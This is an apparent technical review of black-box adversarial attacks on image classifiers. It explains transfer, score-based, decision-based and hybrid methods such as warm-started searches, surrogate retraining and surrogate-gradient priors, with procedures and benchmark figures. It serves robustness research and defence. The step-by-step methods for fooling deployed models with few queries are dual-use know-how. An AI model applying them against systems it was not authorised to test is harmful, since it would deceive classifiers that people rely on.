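# Hybrid adversarial attacks: combining transfer, query and decision-based methods

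## Transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures. In an example from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" may switch to "bus" after a change to the pixels that most people would not notice. Researchers build such inputs to find out how fragile a model is and to train more robust ones.

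How attackers build adversarial images depends on their access to the model. In the white-box setting, they have the whole model and can calculate which pixel changes push it towards a mistake. Many deployed models, however, sit behind an interface that accepts an image and returns an answer, so the attacker must work without the internals of the model under attack (the target model). This black-box setting has three basic types of attack. A transfer attack crafts the image on a surrogate model, which the attacker holds in full, and sends the result to the target. A score-based attack queries the target repeatedly and uses the confidence scores it returns. A decision-based (or hard-label) attack also queries the target repeatedly but uses only the predicted label. A hybrid attack uses both surrogates and queries to the target.

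### The perturbation budget

Write x for the unaltered image, called the seed, y for its true label and f for the target model. A perturbation d turns the seed into an adversarial example if

f(x + d) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change. Without it the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a bus. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, which allows a big change in a few places if the rest of the image barely changes.

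A digital image usually stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets an attack raise or lower each number by at most 4, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 116 to 124. This is about 1.6% of the full range, but the attack may change all of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224×224 image at once. Budgets vary between studies (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 are all common), and success rates measured under different budgets are not comparable.

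The condition above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must make f(x + d) equal a particular label t. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, only one of the 999 wrong labels then counts as success, and targeted attacks generally take far more effort.

### Transfer attacks

The standard tool for crafting an adversarial example on a surrogate is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a classifier relies on a loss, a number L that grows as the model's output gets further from the true label, and on the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which a small change raises it fastest. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial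 Attacks*, write the step for an L-infinity budget as

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) ).

Each round moves every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The operation Π then clips any value that falls outside the budget. After ten or twenty rounds, without querying the target, the attacker has an image that almost certainly fools the surrogate, and sends it to the target in the hope that it will fool that too.

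Adversarial images crafted on one model often fail to fool another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, with a budget of 16/255. They used a version of PGD that starts from the seed itself to craft images on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. These images had an attack success rate (the share of attacked images that a model misclassifies) of 99.6% on ResNet-50, 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, 17.7% on Inception-v3, and 7.5% on a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different.

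Optimizing harder against the surrogate does not improve transfer and may even reduce it. In the same tests, a single large gradient step fooled ResNet-50 only about half the time, yet its images transferred to VGG-16 in 54.6% of cases, well above the rate for the ten-step version. The usual explanation is that many small steps overfit by exploiting quirks specific to the surrogate. Newer methods average or smooth the gradient to avoid this. One of them, GRA, reached 46.3% on the vision transformer, which is a large improvement but still leaves more than half of the images failing at a generous budget. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks carry no guarantee of success, so the attacker cannot be sure that any particular image will work. A pure transfer attack also has no follow-up step if the target gives the right label.

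### Score-based attacks

Confidence scores provide something to go on. If the target returns "tiger cat, 91%" for one image and "tiger cat, 90%" for a slightly different one, the second change was a step in the right direction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, turned this into an estimate of the gradient that PGD would have used. For the i-th colour value, nudge it up by a tiny amount h, query the target, nudge it down by h, query again, and divide the difference by the distance between the two points:

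g_i ≈ [ L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h.

Here e_i means "change only value i", and the attacker computes L from the returned scores. The method is simple and fairly accurate, but it needs too many queries. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colours, or 268,203 values, so one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore updated a random batch of 128 values at a time instead of computing complete gradients. They also started with a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, stretched to cover the image, and concentrated later queries on regions where earlier changes had been large.

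It turned out that one can do without the gradient altogether. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Square Attack*, is a random search. It tracks the margin, meaning the score of the true label minus the highest score among the others; once the margin drops below zero, the target has misclassified the image. The search runs as follows:

1. Cover the seed with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at the limit of the budget, with a random sign for each colour.
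2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, push all the values inside it to plus ε or minus ε.
3. Query the target. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at about 5% of the image's area, until the label changes or the queries run out.

Convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that a solid square completely disturbs more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. Their measurements on ResNet-50 support this. With a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, while using squares of uniform colour took 73, with a median of 11. The square attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on at most 0.3% of the images on any of the three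 networks compared.

Those figures come from untargeted attacks on undefended networks with a fairly loose perturbation budget, so they don't show that the query problem has gone away. Under an L2 budget, the average on Inception-v3 rose to 1,100 queries, and 7.1% of the attacks still failed at a limit of 10,000. For hardened models that classify handwritten digits, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries and 50 restarts, and the attack came within 0.12 percentage points of the best white-box result on one of the models. With those limits, the attack is good for testing one's own model but expensive for anyone who pays per query.

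### Decision-based attacks

When the target model returns only a label, most small changes to the seed image leave the output unchanged. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the seed. This can be random noise for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack uses a real image from the class the attacker wants. The attack then moves the image towards the seed while keeping it on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the surface that separates images given the seed's correct label from the rest.

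At each step, the attacker moves in a random direction along a sphere centred on the seed, which keeps the distance to the seed constant, and then moves a short way inwards. The attacker keeps the new image if the target still mislabels it, and otherwise goes back and tries another direction. The attacker also adjusts the step sizes along the way. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at close range, so about half of the sideways moves should remain misclassified, and a much lower share is a sign that the steps are too long.

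Given enough queries, the Boundary Attack works very well. On ResNet-50, its final perturbations were smaller than those of the Carlini and Wagner attack and only slightly larger than those of DeepFool, both leading white-box attacks. But it took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. An attacker who only needs the change to be hard to see can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the image already looked like the seed after around 10,000 queries. Later methods need fewer queries, although *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still reports that decision-based attacks require up to tens of thousands, most of them very similar to one another.

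The cause is that each query in the Boundary Attack returns at most one bit of information, whether the image is still adversarial, while a score also shows how close the decision was. However, some defences work by flattening the scores or hiding the gradient, and neither affects a search that uses only labels. Brendel and colleagues tested this on one such defence, defensive distillation. A simple gradient attack failed completely against it. The Boundary Attack still found perturbations, which were about as large as those for the undefended model on handwritten digits and about twice as large in squared distance on small photographs.

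Real interfaces often fall between these cases and return scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one designed for this situation. Their adaptation of the Square Attack clearly outperformed the existing attack in targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries and a score for the top label only. A decision-based attack that ignored the score did even better over most of that query range, which suggests that extra information strengthens an attack only if the search is designed to use it.

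### Adversarial training and the usual measures

The main defence in this literature is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, each round of training runs PGD against the current model, replaces the images with the perturbed versions under their correct labels, and updates the weights on those. The result is a robust model.

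Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, also shows how much a transfer attack depends on the choice of surrogate. The robust model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 45.8%, and attack images from a separately trained robust copy reduced it to 64.2%. Images from a copy with ordinary training were nearly useless in this test, reducing accuracy only to 86.0%.

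Robust models have improved considerably since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, with the smaller budget of 4/255, the 30 listed models average 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack. Their accuracy on unaltered images is on average 8.5 points below that of ordinary models with the same architecture.

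The percentages under attack are robust accuracy, the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each one within the budget. Any measured value is an upper limit, because a better attack might have found more errors. The attack success rate describes the same result from the attacker's side. If researchers count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, they can calculate this rate from the accuracy before and after. For example, a fall from 93.6% to 75.28% means that about 20% of the attacks succeeded. The formula of Wang and colleagues instead includes every wrong label, so the target's ordinary mistakes count as attack successes unless the evaluator first removes the images that the target misclassifies without an attack.

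Query counts can also be misleading. Researchers normally set a limit, often 10,000 queries per image, and report the average or median over successful attacks only, so a method that fails on all the hard images looks more efficient than it is. Under the L2 budget on Inception-v3, the Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and the SimBA attack averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images. On the images that every method in the comparison solved, the Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA needed 647.

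The other common measure is distortion, the norm of the final perturbation. It matters most for decision-based attacks, which usually minimize the perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. Papers on hybrid attacks often claim stealth, which can mean low distortion, few queries, few queries that the target flags as bad content, or queries that do not resemble one another.

### Two kinds of hybrid

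Hybrid attacks try to combine the main advantage of transfer attacks, which need no queries to the target model, with the ability of query attacks to correct their mistakes using the model's responses, which usually takes many queries. Suya and colleagues classify hybrids by whether the transfer attack helps the query attack or the reverse.

In most hybrid attacks, the surrogates help the query search. A surrogate can provide a better starting point, called a warm start, by letting the search begin from an image that a transfer attack has already perturbed. It can also narrow down the directions worth trying. The Square Attack and the Boundary Attack draw their moves from a fixed procedure without guidance from a surrogate. Adding a prior, which is a direction computed on a surrogate, lets the search favour moves that would have worked on that surrogate.

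In the remaining hybrids, the target's answers improve the surrogates. The attacker may fine-tune a surrogate on images that the target has labelled, so that the two models agree more closely, or may use the answers to weight several surrogates. Some attacks do both. Suya and colleagues mention one exception that fits neither description well, in which queries help to pick the most promising surrogate from a set.

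Researchers also use "combining attacks" more loosely, to mean running several methods on the same image or merging the steps of two similar ones. AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench figures, bundles four attacks, including the Square Attack. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) built 98 pairs from 15 transfer attacks and found that pairing generally raised the success rate, to 78.5% for the best pair. These pairs are not hybrids, because they don't query the target while crafting the image. The same benchmark also has a category called "combination" for score-based attacks that use surrogates, which are hybrids.

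In that benchmark, which covers 29 query-based attacks, the strongest method that used scores and the strongest that used only labels both relied on surrogates. This is good evidence that surrogates save queries, but Andriushchenko and colleagues object that query counts leave out the resources needed to train the surrogates, which are considerable for ImageNet. Ready-made models have since weakened that objection, though only where a suitable one exists. Suya and colleagues classify hybrids built on such models as assuming training data very similar to the target's, and warn that attacks transfer much less well when the data differ. Comparisons between methods can also mislead. One published paper reported beating an older query attack that had no surrogates, but when Suya and colleagues gave that attack surrogates, the paper's claim of superiority no longer held.

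## Starting a query search from a failed transfer attack

The simplest hybrid attack is a warm start, which begins the query search from the image produced by a failed transfer attack instead of from the seed. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested this on three datasets in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. They reasoned that models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, so an image that has crossed the surrogates' boundaries is probably closer to the target's boundary than the seed is. They also tried retraining the surrogates on the target's outputs, which helped on only one of two datasets. They found no sign that surrogate gradients could guide the search.

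### The Hybrid Batch Attack step by step

The attacker in this study receives the scores for all classes and already has several surrogates trained for the same task as the target. For each seed, the attack runs as follows:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD against all the surrogates at once, using the sum of their losses. The resulting image is the candidate.
2. Send the candidate to the target. If the target gives the label the attacker wants, the attack has succeeded with a single query.
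3. Otherwise, start a score-based search from the candidate, and stop when it succeeds or reaches the query limit.

Throughout the search, the perturbation budget stays centred on the seed:

‖x_search − x_seed‖∞ ≤ ε.

The budget has to be centred on the seed because the candidate may already have used much of it. Suppose the budget is 13 out of 255 and PGD has raised a red value from 120 to 133. If the search could change the candidate by another 13, the value could reach 146, a change of twice the budget. With the budget centred on the seed, the search can lower the value as far as 107 but cannot raise it further.

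Suya and colleagues used two existing methods for the search, AutoZOOM and NES. Both avoid ZOO's slow estimate of one colour value at a time. Instead, they nudge the whole image in a random direction u and see how the score changes. In AutoZOOM the estimate is

g ≈ [ (f_t(x + h·u) − f_t(x)) / h ] · u,

where f_t is the score of the class the attacker wants and h is a small number. This takes two queries per step and gives a rough gradient. NES, short for natural evolution strategies, averages over many random directions and passes the result to PGD.

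The main tests used undefended models, and the attacker had the difficult goal of making the target choose the class it normally scores lowest. The tests used 1,000 seeds each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 4,000 queries per seed, and 100 seeds from ImageNet. The L-infinity budget was 0.3 for the digits and 0.05, about 13/255, for the colour photographs. The target on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network. The surrogates were three much smaller networks on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on ImageNet.

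The main measure is the mean number of queries per adversarial example, which is the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, divided by the number of successful attacks.

| Dataset | Search | Direct transfer | Success from seed | Success from candidate | Queries from seed | Queries from candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 91.3% | 98.9% | 1,610 | 282 |
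| MNIST | NES | 62.8% | 77.5% | 89.2% | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 63.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | NES | 3.4% | 100% | 100% | 18,797 | 14,430 |

### Where the saving comes from

The hybrid attack needed fewer queries in every case, but the table combines two effects. Some candidates fool the target immediately, and the others give the search a better starting point.

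The AutoZOOM results on CIFAR-10 make it possible to separate the two. Of the 1,000 seeds, 636 transferred directly at one query each. The search succeeded on another 346, at an average of 781 queries. The total is about 271,000 queries (636 + 346 × 781) for 982 adversarial examples, which gives the average of 276 in the table. AutoZOOM needed 2,143 queries per success when it started from the seeds of the images that did not transfer.

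Now imagine an attacker who accepts the direct transfers but starts every search from the original seed. The average would be about

(636 + 346 × 2,143) / 982 ≈ 756 queries.

Direct transfers therefore reduce the average from 1,203 to about 756, and better starting points reduce it to 276, so each accounts for roughly half of the reduction. This split is approximate because it assumes that a search from the seed would succeed on the same number of remaining images. If all 71 failures of the search from the seed were among those images, direct transfers would account for about 57% of the reduction.

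On ImageNet, only about three images in 100 transferred directly, so almost all of the saving comes from better starting points. The saving is also smaller, at 23% with NES and 32% with AutoZOOM, compared with 77% for AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10. A candidate can therefore be useful even when almost no images transfer, although the search still needs most of the queries it would otherwise use.

On CIFAR-10, the candidate was a better starting point than the seed for 98.6% of images with AutoZOOM and 95.6% with NES. An attacker therefore loses little by always starting from the candidate instead of checking which is better for each image.

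Ensembles of surrogates performed much better than single surrogates. The best single surrogate had a transfer rate of 53% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on digits, while the ensembles exceeded 60% on both. On ImageNet, the best single surrogate had a transfer rate of 0.2%. Compared with single surrogates, the ensembles reduced the number of queries by an average of 45% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on digits.

### Robust targets and robust surrogates

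The same attack barely helped against the robust CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had released. The attacks were untargeted because the model had been adversarially trained against untargeted attacks. Candidates from the three ordinary surrogates transferred 10.1% of the time, and starting from them reduced the queries AutoZOOM needed per adversarial example by only 3.8%, from 2,632 to 2,532. The reduction with NES was 0.7%.

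Suya and colleagues suspected that ordinary models were poor surrogates for attacking a robust model. Earlier research had suggested that robust models rely on an object's main features, while ordinary models also use faint patterns that an attack can easily disturb. If so, a perturbation that exploits those patterns would have little effect on a robust model. To test this, they replaced the three ordinary surrogates with two adversarially trained ones, a DenseNet and a ResNet.

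The transfer rate rose from 10.1% to 40.7%. The reduction in queries rose from 3.8% to 20.5% with AutoZOOM and reached 32.1% with NES. AutoZOOM's success rate increased only slightly, from 65.3% to 68.7%. The candidate was a better starting point than the seed for 95.5% of images, up from 73.1%.

The fourfold increase in transfers reduced the number of queries by only 20.5% because most queries went to images that the attack never solved. Even with robust surrogates, AutoZOOM failed on about 313 of the 1,000 images and used the full 4,000 queries on each. These failures account for roughly 1.25 million of the attack's 1.44 million queries, while the direct transfers used almost none.

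Robust surrogates did worse against the ordinary CIFAR-10 target, reducing the transfer rate from 63.6% to 18.4% and the query savings with AutoZOOM from 77.1% to 35.7%. An attacker who does not know how the target was trained might therefore want a mixture. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of the five surrogates and found none that worked well against both targets. With all five together, 63.5% of candidates transferred to the ordinary model but only 9.5% to the robust one. They attribute this to PGD lowering the combined loss most easily by exploiting the ordinary models, which leaves the robust ones with little influence on the result. They suggest trying different ensembles on the first few seeds and keeping the one that transfers best.

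Starting AutoZOOM from a transfer candidate made almost no difference against the robust digit model. The attack succeeded on 7.5% of images either way and needed around 50,000 queries per success. The surrogates were all ordinary models, so the result is little evidence of what a robust ensemble would have achieved.

### Retraining surrogates on the target's answers

Suya and colleagues fine-tuned the surrogates on images that the target had labelled during the search. They used only the images produced by steps along the estimated gradient, not the randomly perturbed ones used to estimate it, because the former should be more informative about the decision boundary. They retrained the surrogates after every 50 seeds on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR-10, then measured transfer on 1,000 images not used in the attack.

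On digits, retraining the surrogates raised the transfer rate from 60.6% to 74.7% with AutoZOOM and to 76.9% with NES, and it lowered AutoZOOM's query count from 282 to 194. Against the robust digit model, retraining cut NES's queries per success from 69,275 to 51,429, and the surrogates became more robust in the process.

On CIFAR-10, the same procedure made the surrogates less effective. Their transfer rate fell from 65.6% to 19.7% with AutoZOOM and to 40.7% with NES, and the number of queries rose from 276 to 459 with AutoZOOM and from 340 to 427 with NES. Suya and colleagues did not test retraining on ImageNet because of the computation required. They suspect that images from one search are too similar and too unnatural to train a good photograph classifier. In their blog post about the project, *USENIX Security 2020*, they left open whether the method could work on complex datasets.

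Other researchers soon showed that it could. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, built an attack called LeBA around SimBA, a search that tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that help. LeBA alternates between SimBA and a transfer attack, so it gets a fresh push from the surrogate at intervals as well as a warm start. It also retrains the surrogate on changes in the target's scores, where Suya and colleagues had used labels. For two successive images x and x′, it adjusts the surrogate so that

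g_s · (x′ − x) ≈ γ · [ log P(x′) − log P(x) ],

where g_s is the surrogate's gradient, P is the relevant score from the target and γ corrects for a difference in scale. The left side is the change that the surrogate predicts, and the right side is the change that the attacker observed. This trains the surrogate's gradient directly, which is what a transfer attack uses. A second, less important part of the training brings the surrogate's scores closer to the target's.

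Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with 1,000 ImageNet images and an L2 budget. SimBA needed 725 queries on average when it used the surrogate only to choose pixels. Adding the transfer attack reduced this to 296, and retraining the surrogate reduced it to 244. Most of the gain came from the transfer attack, which on its own fooled the target only 49% of the time. On a separate set of 1,000 images, retraining reduced the average from 183 to 151. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, however, retraining barely changed the average, from 337 to 338.

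An even stronger test is to begin without any pretrained surrogate. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) trained its surrogates from random weights, using only the target's scores for images already sent to it. Its attack, QueryNet, uses the surrogates and versions of the Square Attack to craft several candidates for each seed. The surrogates then rank the candidates so that the attacker sends only the most promising one. After each round, QueryNet updates the surrogates' weights and searches for better network architectures.

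On a CIFAR-10 target with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, QueryNet averaged 16 queries, compared with 53 for the Square Attack. The advantage shrinks with tighter budgets, with averages of 210 and 366 at 8/255, and 1,103 and 1,372 at 4/255. QueryNet also attacked almost 10,000 images together, so even at 16 queries per image the surrogates were trained on around 150,000 answers. Someone attacking a single image would not have that much training data. On ImageNet, where repeated training would have taken too much computing time, surrogates trained once from scratch lowered the average for Inception-v3 only from 132 to 123 queries, while pretrained surrogates lowered it to 75.

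These results suggest that the failure on CIFAR-10 was due more to the training method than to the dataset. QueryNet learned from much more varied images, which fits Suya and colleagues' explanation. But LeBA learned from small batches of similar images and still improved, probably because scores and score differences contain much more information than labels. The results are not conclusive, since both later studies tested untargeted attacks, which are easier.

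LeBA's figures also have a practical problem. Many studies send the target model images with finer colour values than an ordinary image file can store, which preserves tiny changes that rounding would erase. When Chen and colleagues repeated LeBA's attack on ResNet-50 with ordinary 8-bit images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the average number of queries rose from 121 to 539, and the target's accuracy after the attack rose from 1.1% to 11.9%.

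### Choosing the easiest seeds

An attacker who has 100 photographs and needs any ten of them to fool the target can skip the difficult ones. Suya, Evans and Tian had already proposed this in an earlier poster, *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, because the number of queries varies widely between seed images. In the ImageNet tests with NES, the tenth of the non-transferring images that needed the fewest queries took 1,522 on average, about a tenth of the overall mean.

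It is hard to tell in advance which seeds will need few queries. To identify them, Suya and colleagues first ranked all the candidates by how many surrogates each one fooled, breaking ties in favor of those that took fewer PGD steps. They then sent each candidate to the target once, in that order, to find the direct transfers.

If this did not yield enough successes, they ranked the remaining candidates by the scores that the target had just returned. For a wanted class t, the ranking uses

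loss(x) = max( 0, max over i ≠ t of log f_i(x) − log f_t(x) ).

A low value means the target class nearly has the highest score. The search starts with the examples that have the lowest values, and ranking them needs no extra queries because the attacker already has the scores.

The next table shows the total queries for AutoZOOM on ImageNet with 100 seeds. In the random order, the attacker finishes with each image before trying the next. The perfect order assumes the attacker knows beforehand how many queries each image needs.

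| Successes wanted | Random order | Two-phase order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,046 | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | 45,136 | 39 | 2 |
| 5 | 135,406 | 18,351 | 3,992 |
| 10 | 285,855 | 78,844 | 34,949 |

For ten successes, the two-phase order saved 72% of the queries. The result for one success, 28 queries, is more striking, but ranking explains little of it. If three of the 100 candidates transfer and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success should come after about 25 queries on average. The saving comes from trying every candidate once before starting any search that needs many queries.

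Ranking matters more when the attacker wants ten successes. About three would come from direct transfers, and the other seven would take roughly 31,000 queries each if the attacker chose the images at random, or about 210,000 in total. The two-phase order needed less than 40% of that. Ranking also helped in the first phase on the robust CIFAR-10 model, where ten direct transfers from ordinary surrogates took 20 queries in ranked order and 101 in random order.

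Ranking by the target's scores seems to work better on candidates than on unaltered seeds. Without surrogates, AutoZOOM needed 32,490 queries for its first success on ImageNet when it ranked the seeds this way, and 22,178 when it took them in random order. Suya and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that ImageNet models overfit to natural photographs, so their scores for unaltered images poorly predict how hard an attack will be.

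The average number of queries can overstate a model's safety. If an attacker can choose among many equally useful images, an attack can take far fewer queries than the average. The average is a better guide when the attacker needs one particular image, such as a photograph of a specific person.

### Warm starts since 2019

The query counts in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* are now mainly of historical interest, because both the transfer attacks and the query searches it combines have improved. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Inception-v3, NES averaged 1,726 queries and succeeded on 88.2% of the images, while the Square Attack averaged 352 and succeeded on 99.4%. A warm start can save fewer queries when the search already needs so few.

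Transfer attacks have improved too. In a later survey, Suya and colleagues ran newer transfer attacks until their success rates levelled off. The success rate of one, MIDI-FGSM, rose from below 20% to nearly 80% in targeted attacks on an ImageNet DenseNet. It fooled the surrogates almost from the start, so an attacker who stopped then would have missed most of the gain. But against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates continued to improve.

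The same survey combined the two newer kinds of attack by crafting candidates on four surrogates and running the Square Attack only on the images that failed to transfer. This took 117 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the Square Attack alone and 1,242 for ODS-RGF, a more complicated method that used the same surrogates. Both the Square Attack and the combination succeeded on every image. If the remaining images were of average difficulty, a transfer rate of about 95% would be enough to explain the drop in queries. The result is therefore strong evidence for trying a transfer attack first, but weaker evidence for starting the query search from a failed candidate.

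An attacker can find a good starting point without a surrogate. *Copy and Paste* (2019) made starting images for targeted attacks by inserting small patches from pictures of the target class, and reported 81% fewer queries than earlier results. This is a useful comparison for any hybrid attack, because attackers without a surrogate may be able to get part of the benefit of a warm start.

Researchers have since extended warm starts to vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes Attack-VLM, which crafts images on surrogates and uses them to start a gradient-free search on the target. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, which transfers a whole distribution of perturbations instead of a single image. It learns the distribution from surrogates, keeps part of it fixed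 and uses queries to adapt the rest to the target.

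## Steering a score-based search with surrogate gradients

A warm start uses the surrogates only to choose where the search begins. The surrogates could also guide every later step, because an attacker can compute their gradients at the current image without querying the target. In 2019, two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether this would help.

Suya and colleagues tested the idea while developing the Hybrid Batch Attack. They ran white-box attacks on their surrogates for MNIST and CIFAR-10, saved the intermediate images, and compared the surrogate and target gradients at those images. The two were almost orthogonal, as earlier work had found on ImageNet. They suggested this may be because the gradients of deep networks are noisy and change sharply with small changes to the image. They concluded that simply combining the two gradients was not feasible, and dropped the idea.

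Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, used one surrogate's gradient as a prior for a score-based search on ImageNet. Under an L2 budget, the prior reduced the average number of queries by 43% to 61%, depending on the model attacked. Suya and colleagues acknowledged this result but noted that the attacks were untargeted, and left open whether surrogate gradients could help in targeted attacks.

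### Prior-guided random gradient-free estimation

Cheng and colleagues started from random gradient-free estimation (RGF). Like NES, RGF nudges the image in q random directions, called probes. Each probe u has length 1 and gives the slope of the target's loss along u. RGF averages the results into a rough gradient for a PGD step. They used 50 probes per step.

Their version, prior-guided RGF or P-RGF, tilts every probe towards the surrogate's gradient. If v is that gradient scaled to length 1, each probe is

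u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r,

where r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. The square roots keep the length of u at 1. When λ is 0, the probes ignore the prior. When λ is 1, every probe is the prior itself, so there is no point in sending 50 of them, and the attacker simply steps along v.

The best λ depends on how well the prior matches the target's gradient. Let a be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cheng and colleagues derived the λ that minimises the expected error of the estimate, ignoring errors in its length because PGD needs only the direction. For an image with d colour values,

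λ = 0 if a² ≤ 1 / (d + 2q − 2),

λ = 1 if a² ≥ (2q − 1) / (d + 2q − 2),

and between those limits

λ = (1 − a²)(a²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2a²dq − a⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1).

A better prior raises λ. If the prior is better than a random direction, more probes lower λ because the attacker learns more from the target itself.

The attacker has to estimate a with queries. This value equals the slope of the loss along v divided by the length of the target's gradient. Measuring the slope takes one extra query. To estimate the length, the attacker measures the slope in ten random directions. The squared slope in a random direction averages 1/d of the gradient's squared length, so the attacker multiplies the mean squared slope by d and takes the square root. The length changes slowly during an attack, so Cheng and colleagues measured it only once every ten steps.

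These measurements also protect the attacker from a bad prior. If v points away from the target's gradient, the slope along v is negative, so the attacker reverses v. If v is nearly useless, λ falls to 0 and the attack goes back to random probing, wasting only the few queries used to estimate a.

A fixed λ does not offer this protection. In attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, RGF succeeded on 94.4% of images and averaged 1,565 queries. Setting λ to 0.5 throughout lowered the success rate to 85.4% and did not reduce the number of queries. With the adaptive λ, the attack succeeded on 93.8% of images and averaged 979 queries.

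### Why an almost orthogonal gradient can help

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal. A prior can therefore be nearly orthogonal to the target's gradient and still be much better than a random probe.

The squared cosine gives the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along a direction. For the prior, this share is a². For a random direction it averages 1/d, because the shares along d perpendicular directions add up to 1. A set of k random directions captures about k/d in total, so the prior captures as much as k random directions when a² = k/d, or

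k = a²d.

A cosine of 0.05 between the surrogate and target gradients corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees. The value is illustrative, though it fits Suya and colleagues' description of the cosine as close to zero. At this angle, the surrogate gradient is worth about 2 random directions for an MNIST digit (784 values), 8 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 376 for a 224×224 ImageNet image (150,528 values). It can therefore replace hundreds of queries per step on large images but is nearly worthless on small ones.

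Cheng and colleagues' formulas lead to the same conclusion. With 50 probes on an ImageNet image of that size, λ reaches 1 at a cosine of 0.026, so at a cosine of 0.05 the attacker would skip the probes and follow the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, λ reaches 1 at a cosine of 0.18. At 0.05, the best λ is about 0.01, and the 50 tilted probes capture 1.65% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 1.60% for ordinary random probes.

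If their cosines were around this level, Suya and colleagues therefore had good reason to expect little from surrogate gradients on digits and small photographs. The near-orthogonality on ImageNet was much weaker evidence against using them.

The calculation applies to a single step. On Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start of an attack and became less useful as the attack went on. The average λ fell accordingly, which is another reason no fixed λ worked as well.

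### What P-RGF saved

The main experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the L2 budget was √(0.001d), enough to change every value by about 8 on a 0–255 scale. The table shows the average number of queries in successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

| Target | RGF | P-RGF | RGF, coarse grid | P-RGF, coarse grid |
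|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 (97.7%) | 745 (98.1%) | 910 (99.1%) | 649 (99.1%) |
| VGG-16 | 749 (99.8%) | 331 (99.6%) | 372 (100%) | 250 (99.8%) |
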